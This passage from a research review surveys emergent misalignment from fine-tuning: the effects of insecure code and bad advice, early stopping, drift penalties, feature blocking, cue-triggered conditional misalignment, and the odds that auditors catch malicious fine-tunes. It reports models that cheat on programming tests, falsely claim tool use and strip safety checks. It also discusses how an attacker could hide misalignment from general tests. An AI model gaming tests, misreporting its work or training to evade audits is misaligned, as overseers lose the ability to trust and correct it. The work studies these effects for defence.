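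The July 2026 experiment suggests that the difference is indeed small. The first training step on either version pushed Qwen2.5-14B toward misaligned answers, and the version with undisclosed flaws pushed it only about 7% harder. A step on harmless chat pushed in the same direction at least as directly. This suggests that any fine-tuning somewhat erodes alignment, and that character adds a smaller effect.

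### What training on security material did

Training sets about computer security are the closest published substitute for training a cyber skill, and they affect models differently than bad advice does. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were less misaligned in every category than those trained on wrong advice. The insecure-code models gave fewer incorrect answers and more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, whereas for health advice it appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong.

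Comparing Costa and Vicente's results for secure and insecure code shows how much of the change comes from the flaws in the code. GPT-4o scored the answers on the usual alignment and coherence scales.

| Model | Alignment, original | Alignment, secure | Alignment, insecure | Coherence, original | Coherence, secure | Coherence, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
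| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Alignment fell sharply in all four models after training on insecure code. In the OpenAI models, secure code had almost no effect on alignment, so the flaws in the insecure code must have caused the fall. Qwen3-235B lost more coherence from secure code than from insecure code. Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek-V3.1. After either kind of training, most of its answers to the open-ended questions were computer code, and the judge could score only 18 of the 240 answers from the version trained on insecure code. An attacker who trains carelessly on code may get a model that answers everything in code, whether or not its values change.

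Harmful fine-tuning affects smaller models less. In EMERGE, which tested no model above 70 billion parameters, the typical misalignment rate after training on insecure code was zero. In the July 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on undisclosed flaws and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course material, the opposite of the original result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that emergent misalignment is consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters and that stopping training early can avoid it. Size can't be the only factor, because EMERGE found no clear relationship between size and the average change in behaviour over all its training sets.

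The origin of the code seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that human programmers had written for real projects. As long as the model remained coherent, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Programmers usually make such mistakes by accident, so their code may be weak evidence of malice, which would fit the persona account. But the functions were also presented without the surrounding program, which may have made the flaws harder for the model to detect.

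Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tests by tampering with the tests or writing in the expected answers. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they became more likely to claim to have used tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. If an attacker trains a model by rewarding it for solving hacking puzzles, and the model finds ways to fool the grader, it might also learn to deceive its user.

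Kabir and Tiganj rewarded models for complying with requests about security risks, using only eight examples. The models then complied with harmful requests in nearly all of 16 categories, a much wider spread than Mushtaq and colleagues found after training on cybersecurity requests. The personality results cover only models trained on a mixture of subjects, so the effect of the security examples on personality is unknown.

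### How to test the hypothesis on a real skill

None of these training sets made a model better at attacking computers or building weapons. The closest to weapons training was a set of ordinary chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues collected from a question-and-answer site. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the most popular answers to the same questions caused a milder form of it. This suggests that even accurate technical data can harm a model's persona. The result may also reflect the rough style of human-written answers, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on human data gave misaligned answers mainly when it had also become somewhat incoherent.

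A proper test would start from a helpful-only model, so that lost refusals couldn't be mistaken for a change of character. Researchers would train one copy on accurate answers to dangerous technical requests, and another on answers to the same requests that secretly sabotage the user. They would train a third on correct answers to harmless requests in a related subject. After confirming that the first copy had gained the skill, they would compare how all three behave on unrelated subjects, including whether they deceive or harm ordinary users.

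If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should behave much like the third, and only the second should become broadly malicious. The belief account predicts the same result, so the experiment would need another training set to separate the two, such as true answers that the model gives in order to hurt the person asking. If erosion is the main cause, the first and third copies should both drift as training goes on. The persona account also predicts that the stated purpose of the requests matters. Researchers could test this by training one copy on answers to users who describe authorised work and another on identical technical answers to users who describe a crime, then checking whether only the crime examples change the model's character.

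Researchers could do much of this with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material, but to get results about real weapons or cyber skills, they would need training data that few organisations can safely hold.

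## Whether shorter or gentler training keeps the change narrow

Most studies of persona change tested models only at the end of training. But whoever runs the training decides how long it lasts, how large each weight update is and what the training objective penalises. If a model learns the trained behaviour before its character changes, the trainer could stop in between. Researchers have tested this and several related ideas as ways to protect honest developers whose data turns out to contain something harmful, but an attacker could use most of them too.

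### Stopping early after training on code

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code. The open models had 4 to 671 billion parameters. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Training lasted about 40 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), and they trained nearly every open model twice with different random seeds.

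To measure misalignment, the researchers had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored worse than the copy trained on secure code by a statistically significant margin.

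Only 2 of the 12 open models were misaligned in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 (by 3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (by 1.0 and 1.2 points). Three others were misaligned in one run. GPT-4o was misaligned by 2.4 points, although it still refused 98.1% of harmful prompts in a test, down from 99.0% before training.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, about every five steps. At each one they tested how securely the model wrote code and calculated how much of the insecure habit it had learned:

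$$\text{task progress} = \frac{s_{\text{start}} - s_{\text{now}}}{s_{\text{start}} - s_{\text{end}}}$$

Here s is the security score, which falls as the model learns to write flawed code. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. By then the model had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and 100% in the other by step 8, so the remaining 32 steps taught it little more of the task but made it misaligned.

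OpenAI's service returns only the finished model, so the researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early. They used a much lower learning rate instead, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

These results would encourage an attacker, but a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B finished 0.99 points worse than its secure copy and counted as aligned, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned at 1.02 points worse. The search also started from the last checkpoint and worked backwards, so a single lucky score could make a run look safe for longer than it was.

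A bigger problem for the attacker is that learning to find unknown flaws in real software would take far more training than learning to write insecure code, which is easy for a capable model. Nothing in this experiment suggests that the model would learn the harder skill before becoming misaligned.

Stopping early could have prevented most losses of truthfulness, but not all. Thirteen runs made models less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In 11 of them, stopping early could have avoided the loss with at least 93% of the task learned. In the other two, accuracy fell when the model had learned 5.9% of the task in one case and none of it in the other. An attacker who needs reliable answers might care more about this lost accuracy than about a change in the model's character.

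Stopping early also did not always remove the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave some of the models instructions to be evil or malicious, or to write insecure code. With these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and far above the secure copy (21% to 27%). In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained one.

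### The medical case, where stopping early failed

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, and all twelve became misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint. The other eleven had made, on average, 38.6% of their progress by their last safe checkpoint. The best had made 72.4%, so none had reached 90%.

For the medical models, progress means the fall in training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the exact wording of the training answers. Loss can keep falling after a model has learned to give reckless advice, because the model is still learning the answers' phrasing. The 38.6% is therefore not directly comparable with the 93% for code, although the gap is probably too large for the difference in measures to explain all of it.

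The researchers attribute this to how close the training data is in meaning to the unfinished sentences. Reckless medical advice puts people in danger, and many of the sentences concern harm and human safety. Insecure code is much less related to those subjects, so a model can learn it for a while before the effects spread to them. The results for truthfulness fit this explanation. Only 7 of the 12 medical models became less truthful, and in 4 of those 7 the trainer could have avoided the decline by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the progress.

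Part of the medical result may be the trained behaviour itself rather than spillover. A model trained to be careless about patients' safety is doing roughly what it learned when it carelessly completes a sentence about human safety. For this reason, EMERGE removes test items that share a subject with the training data. If many of the 240 sentences are about human safety, early stopping failed partly because the test was measuring the trained behaviour.

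If side effects spread to topics close in meaning to the training data, they should differ between weapons and cyber training. Instructions for making a weapon are about hurting people, so training on them should quickly affect a model's answers on violence and safety, and stopping early should help little. Much cyber training data looks like ordinary programming, so its side effects should appear later and be easier to avoid.

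It is uncertain, however, what makes two prompts close. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's subject from its task by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They then fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For example, on tutoring prompts in every subject, models trained on bad tutoring were more misaligned than models trained on bad critique. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do.

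If that pattern holds for dangerous skills, training a model on step-by-step weapons instructions would mostly affect how it responds to other requests for advice and instructions, on any subject. Training it to carry out attacks at a command line would mostly affect other command-line work, such as ordinary software maintenance. Researchers who ask only the usual open-ended questions might then miss much of the change.

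Askin and colleagues also trained a small model on an artificial language, where they could control how hard each task was. Misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned well than from tasks that were hard for it. Training a model in a difficult new skill might therefore affect its other behavior less than training it in an easy one, though an artificial language is very different from chemistry.

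All these predictions come from training on bad answers, so they may not hold for training on accurate answers, even if the subject is just as close to violence.

### Different routes to the same training loss

Stopping early gives up some training, so a trainer would prefer a method that fits the data just as well with fewer side effects. Zhang and colleagues looked for one in June 2026 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under different schedules for changing the learning rate during training. Some schedules lowered the rate gradually, some lowered it and then restarted, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it.

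They searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. On a set of 24 questions, they found differences in alignment of up to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was about 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, training loss and alignment correlated at 0.84, so the runs that fitted the bad advice best were usually the most misaligned.

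This result may be compatible with the early-stopping result, because the two studies mostly measure different things. Schreiber and Goldstein compared misalignment with how well the model had learned a behaviour, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with training loss. A model can reach its full rate of insecure code while its loss is still falling, then become misaligned as the loss falls further, in which case both results would be correct. The data also differs. Financial advice resembles medical advice more than it resembles code, and stopping early didn't work well for medical advice either. Measuring loss, learned behaviour and misalignment at the same checkpoints, for both code and advice, would show whether the results really disagree.

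The link between loss and misalignment doesn't hold for every training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA adapters of different ranks (a higher rank means more trainable parameters).

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
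| 32 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

The rank-64 adapters reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 adapters but caused less misalignment. Training all the weights caused even less, with 0.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 LoRA over the same four seeds. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter, unlike a larger one, has too little room to learn the narrow habit separately, so training uses a malicious persona that the model already has. If so, training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily have gentler effects.

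The study compared ranks using one seed, and the same adapters caused little misalignment at any rank in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The advantage of training all the weights also disappeared when the training data was bad medical advice, with 22% of answers misaligned after full training and 25% after LoRA. In both this study and the early-stopping study, methods that kept the effects of insecure code narrow failed to do the same for bad medical advice.

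### Penalties for drifting from the original model

A developer can try to preserve more of the original model by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model's next-token predictions have moved from those of the original model θ₀, and λ sets the weight of this term. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared this penalty with other protections in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They wanted methods that a fine-tuning service could apply to every customer, so they also measured whether a model could still learn its task, including when that task was to give bad advice.

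Two of the other protections temporarily give the model the bad trait so that training builds less of it into the weights. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations, and the other adds an instruction to be evil to its prompts. The trainer removes these additions afterward. The last protection mixes a small number of harmless examples into the training data.

The first two columns of results show the percentage of misaligned answers Qwen2.5-7B gave to general and medical questions after training on bad medical advice. The last two show the percentage of correct answers after harmless training, first on arithmetic in which the symbols have swapped meanings, then on school maths learned by reward.

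| Protection | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, medical | Swapped arithmetic | Maths by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 90.7 |
| Drift penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
| Evil direction | 0.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Evil instruction | 9.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 91.0 |
| Harmless examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 91.3 |

The drift penalty removed most of the misalignment but also about a third of the trained behaviour, and the model couldn't learn the swapped arithmetic at all. This is unsurprising because Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training examples, so it directly discouraged answers to which the original model gave a low probability. The model could still learn to answer questions in Faroese, where its score rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

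The penalty may therefore interfere more with learning behavior that contradicts the original model's than with learning new knowledge. Complying with requests that the original model would refuse is one such behavior, so a provider's penalty might hinder removing refusals more than teaching chemistry. Nobody has tested this on dangerous skills. An attacker training on a private machine could leave the penalty out.

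Adding the evil direction worked best against misalignment, but when the model was trained by reward, its maths accuracy fell from 66.3% before any training to 38.3%. A model trained by reward learns from its own attempts, and the added direction probably made those attempts worse.

Adding harmless examples had the smallest drawbacks. The team chose answers that several misaligned models found much harder to predict than an aligned model did. The maths figure comes from randomly chosen examples instead. With only 5% of the selected data added, the model kept its bad medical advice and lost most of its misalignment elsewhere. That is good for an honest customer, but it is also close to what an attacker wants. Later research found that harmless data can hide misalignment instead of preventing it, and these general questions wouldn't detect the hidden misalignment.

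### Removing or blocking the features behind misalignment

In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer identifies directions in a model's activations that are linked to unwanted concepts and removes them during training. The model learns the task without them and runs normally afterwards. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

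Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that concept ablation gives a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than stopping early. Its main drawback is the labour of finding and interpreting the directions in each new model. Researchers had tested it on only those two models, both much smaller than the ones in which insecure code consistently caused misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

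Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found features that control misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, much as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-4o. They then penalised these features during training instead of removing them. The penalty applied only if one of the features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model, so everything else could change freely.

Across six kinds of bad advice and flawed code, the method reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Compared with unprotected training, the models performed 4.1% worse on the trained task and gave incoherent answers 2.7 percentage points more often. The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice but worked for the other subjects too. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can learn a narrow harmful behavior without most of the wider change, at least at this size.

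When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, the protection weakened and misalignment returned, apparently through features or layers that the penalty didn't cover. The protection might therefore fail before a model learns a hard skill that needs long training.

Interfering with a persona direction can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from its misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from about 24% to 50%. Training may have pushed the weights harder toward the persona to offset the steering. That would also explain why Kaczér and colleagues got the opposite result by adding an evil direction.

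### How much bad data a model tolerates

Cleaning the training data is the simplest protection, and how much it helps depends on how much bad data it takes to cause harm. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% were wrong. The sets covered code, finance, health and law. For finance, health and law, alignment fell noticeably only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. For code, wrong answers had no effect on alignment.

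Wang and colleagues had found a much lower threshold for health advice, about 25%, in the same model. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because Ouyang and colleagues had the model give its most likely answer each time, which would miss misaligned answers that it gives only occasionally. They also report the effects of small amounts of bad data inconsistently, calling the effects of 10% to 25% insignificant in their results section but describing a dramatic drop in both performance and safety in their conclusion. Both teams found that code needs a larger share of bad data than advice does, so that finding is more reliable.

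An honest developer loses no task performance by using good data, though checking it takes effort. In these experiments, performance in the trained subject improved sharply as the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. A threshold for wrong answers is little help in predicting what happens when an attacker's data is accurate but harmful, and nobody has measured what share of such data a model can be trained on before its behaviour changes more broadly.

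### Whether larger models change more

In the early-stopping study, misalignment from insecure code increased with model size. The correlation was 0.67 across the twelve open models and GPT-4o, and 0.90 for the twelve medical models. If this is right, the most capable models, which are the most useful to an attacker, would also be the hardest to change narrowly.

Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship in EMERGE, where a model with 14 billion parameters changed most. But EMERGE stops at 70 billion parameters, and the correlation for code comes mainly from models above 200 billion, so a threshold somewhere above 70 billion would fit both studies. However, few of the models are that large, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion. They also acknowledge that the correlation could come from the two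 models with the largest effects or from differences between model families. Size isn't the only factor, because the base and chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are equally large and the chat version's misalignment was about twice as great.

For bad advice, the evidence conflicts even among smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite *Thought Crime* (2025), in which training on bad medical advice made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned but no more than 9% of Qwen3-8B's. In EMERGE, Qwen3-8B was the more misaligned of the two, though those figures are averages over thirteen training sets and come from one run each. The correlation of 0.67 therefore only weakly supports a steady increase with size. It supports a difference between very large models and the rest somewhat better. The largest model in any of these experiments had 671 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3.

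## Harm that appears only in some contexts, and whether it gives an attack away

Adding good examples to the training data kept the harm narrow in several experiments, but those experiments mostly tested the models on general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked such models the usual eight questions, both unchanged and reworded to resemble the bad training data. Some models that gave no misaligned answers to the unchanged questions gave many to the reworded ones. The team calls this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

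### Poisoned recipes and insecure code

For one experiment, the team had a language model write thousands of recipes. The fish and seafood recipes each contained something poisonous, and all the others were safe. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. For each of the eight questions, it also wrote a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. The main text reports the rate of misaligned answers for three of the sea-related questions: 8.7% for being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. Charts in the paper's appendix, however, show that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

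The effect was much larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with ordinary chats with good answers. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and reply as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate was below 0.4%.

Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mix. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time, so a small share of ordinary chat was enough to hide almost all of the misalignment when the prompt was absent. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, giving misaligned answers 31.2% of the time with the coding prompt at the 20% mix and no more than 2.1% of the time without it at any mix.

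Even a cue that only loosely resembled the training data, a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer, raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers, though by less than a code template did. Under the coding prompt, the overall rate rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A low rate on a few questions is therefore poor evidence that the training data contained little bad material.

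### Later good examples and an innocent purpose

A developer who discovered the problem might try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. Even with all 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

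The remaining 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, since three copies of the model each answered eight questions 100 times. Training on good chat afterwards removed far more of the conditional misalignment than mixing the two kinds of data did, perhaps because later training partly overwrites earlier training.

The team also retested the training data in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the team wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the note said the answer would contain no deliberate errors. Models trained on secure code had misalignment rates near zero with and without the note, so the flawed code was responsible. In GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, the rate with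 the note was only 0.3%.

The GPT-4.1 result slightly weakens the case that training a model to comply with users doesn't change its character. In the course material, users get exactly what they ask for, and the model still became somewhat misaligned in that setting. But its misalignment rate of 7.1% is well below the 43.3% that GPT-4.1 reached under the coding prompt when 90% of its training data was code with undisclosed flaws. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it fits the view that training a model to betray users does more damage than training it to obey them.

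### Harmful training with no good examples

Good training examples might have taught these models when to behave well. To test this, Saxena (2026, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*) left them out and fine-tuned three open models only on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Every training request asked for the answer in a particular format, and this instruction served as the cue. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, without and with the cue.

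| Model | Medicine, no cue | Medicine, cue | Sports, no cue | Sports, cue | Finance, no cue | Finance, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0 | 22.8 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 16.25 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 21.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 26.25 | 6.25 | 32.5 |

The medical models showed little or no misalignment when the prompt lacked the cue, even though their training data included no good examples. Models trained on the same medical data without a cue gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time, so tying the harm to a format confined it almost completely to prompts in that format.

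Saxena calls this semantic containment because the models responded to the meaning of the cue, not just its wording. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings, and less than 0.2% with no such instruction. An inspector could therefore expose the harm without the exact cue, but would still need to guess roughly what it was about.

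### Why some subjects leak more

Financial advice leaked much more than the other two subjects. It also had stronger effects when the cue was present, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. In Llama, the rate without the cue was about two-thirds of the rate with the cue for finance, but only a seventh for sports.

Saxena attributes this to overlap with general knowledge. Ideas such as risk, return and investment come up in many kinds of conversation, so a model can't easily separate bad financial advice from ordinary reasoning. Extreme sports and medicine have more specialised vocabularies and situations.

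The test may partly explain this result. One of the usual eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. A model trained on risky financial advice could answer that question badly every time, for a rate of 12.5%, even if its harm hadn't spread beyond money. The sample also looks small. Every finance and sports figure is a multiple of 1.25 points, which suggests 80 answers per condition, not the 400 the paper describes. If so, Gemma's 6.25% for finance and 2.5% for sports would be five and two bad answers, respectively. The difference between finance and medicine is more reliable in Qwen and Llama.

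Both the subject and the format of the training data affect misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared training sets with the same underlying content in different formats. Data written as requests for advice caused significantly more misalignment than data written as functions for a program to complete, because the test questions also look like requests for advice. This helps explain why models trained on insecure code so often pass such tests, including the models that scored zero on the eight questions in EMERGE.

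If these explanations are right, training a model to manipulate or defraud people would probably affect its everyday conversations more than training it on laboratory procedures or attack code, because persuasion and money are common in everyday conversation. Nobody has tested this on data that teaches a real skill.

### Confined harm is still broad

A low score on ordinary questions can mean that the model's character hasn't changed, or that the change shows only in certain settings. In the second case, the harm in those settings usually goes well beyond what the model was trained to do. After GPT-4o was trained on the recipe data to put poison in fish dishes, it also gave misaligned answers about making money at sea. GPT-4.1, trained on the course material to write flawed code on request, made sexist remarks about women when given the classroom note.

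Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, explain how this could come about. They divide a prompt into the situation a user describes, x, and the request, y. Suppose a training set combines bad medical advice with good answers to general questions. In the bad examples, x and y are both medical. In the good ones, neither is. A model can therefore predict when to answer badly by looking at the situation alone:

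$$P(\text{bad answer} \mid x \text{ is medical}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{bad answer} \mid x \text{ is not medical}) = 0$$

The intended rule is to give bad advice only when a user asks for medical advice. But a rule of misbehaving whenever a user mentions a medical situation fits the training data equally well and may be easier to learn. A model that has learned this second rule will misbehave even when the user mentions a medical situation but asks about something else.

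To test this, Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice and put one sentence about the user's situation in front of each question. They then tried a remedy called ContextLift, which copies these sentences from the training prompts and attaches them to some of the good examples. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned.

| Training data | Security, no cue | Security, cue | Legal, no cue | Legal, cue | Medical, no cue | Medical, cue |
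|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
| With general good examples | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| With ContextLift | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

General good examples hid most of the misalignment on ordinary questions, but one sentence brought much of it back. Most of these misaligned answers went beyond the trained behaviour. When the researchers excluded every prompt that someone could read as asking for advice on the trained subject, the misalignment rates with general good examples were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

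ContextLift's success supports that explanation, because the method breaks the link between the situation and the bad answers and changes little else. Simply repeating good examples didn't help. Attaching sentences from everyday conversations closed about three-quarters of the gap, so the models had apparently learned something about the form of the prompt as well as its subject. The study covers only one small model, trained with LoRA, and the test sentences came from the same subjects as the copied ones, which may make ContextLift look more effective than it is.

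ContextLift protects an honest customer from damage beyond the trained subject, but it doesn't stop anyone from teaching a model to give harmful advice. When asked directly about the trained subject, the models still gave bad answers at least 92.9% of the time.

Confining the harm to the setting the model was trained for also has a drawback for the attacker, who is the person most likely to use it there. Someone who trains a model on hacking data will mostly ask it about hacking, where any change of character would be strongest. If the data taught the model to deceive its user, a clean score on general questions would not show that the attacker could trust its answers about hacking. The attacker might have little to fear if the data gave users accurate help, but none of these experiments used such data.

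### What a clean score or an alarm is worth

An inspector could try to expose conditional misalignment by testing more contexts. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that this is practical for someone who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like, because the cues can be surprising. In one experiment they used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model won't show it later without the instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The trained model gave misaligned answers when told to be a truth-seeking AI. Another model, trained on different data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, took on the persona of Hitler when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

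Whether harmful behavior appears can also depend on the kind of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which safety training removed a model's misalignment on chat questions, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks. An inspector who only chats with a model trained for cyberattacks could miss much of its harmful behavior.

Some clean results may also come from unintended patterns in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers later traced this largely to a difference in answer length. When they evened out the lengths, the models again cycled between misalignment and recovery as the training data changed.

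Bad scores are just as hard to interpret, because ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour too. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, made for purposes ranging from answering medical questions to talking like a pirate. They gave each model 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and subtracted the original model's score.

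In many categories, the fine-tuned models complied more than the originals on average. For Qwen, some of the largest rises were in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, where an inspector would look for an attack. Both families became slightly safer on copyright. The models varied a lot, often by more than the average change. Among the 21 models the team held back for testing, more than a third of the category scores for Qwen and almost half of those for Gemma moved by at least 0.08 points, the team's threshold for a change. Most of the collection appears to be ordinary work, but it includes some research models that their makers trained on insecure or poisoned data.

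Because attacks are presumably rare among a provider's customers, even a good test would mostly flag honest ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 fine-tune in 1,000 is malicious, and that a test catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The chance that a flagged model is malicious is then

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

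Out of 100,000 fine-tunes, the test would flag 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 benign ones, so about 1.8% of the flagged models would be malicious. That is too low to justify banning a customer, but the test would help reviewers decide whom to investigate. They would check fewer than 60 flagged models for each attacker they found, instead of about 1,000 models picked at random. If a flagged model also failed a second test with the same error rates, the chance that it was malicious would rise to about 24%, assuming the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. They probably wouldn't be, because a benign model that had lost some of its refusals could fail both.

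If the test catches 90% of attacks, a pass would lower the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If it catches only 10%, a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,060. Even 10% may be too high for a test that asks a conditionally misaligned model general questions.

Real auditors do not yet catch attacks as well as the invented test. Egler and colleagues measured a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. At those rates, if 1 fine-tune in 1,000 were malicious, about 5% of alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate comes from one mistake in 100 audits of five benign models, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

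One of the benign models, trained on Kashmiri, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Another was trained on the insecure code for teaching, which Egler and colleagues counted as benign because it didn't cause emergent misalignment. Given what Dubiński's team later found in GPT-4.1, flagging such a model might not be entirely a mistake.

### Asking the model what changed

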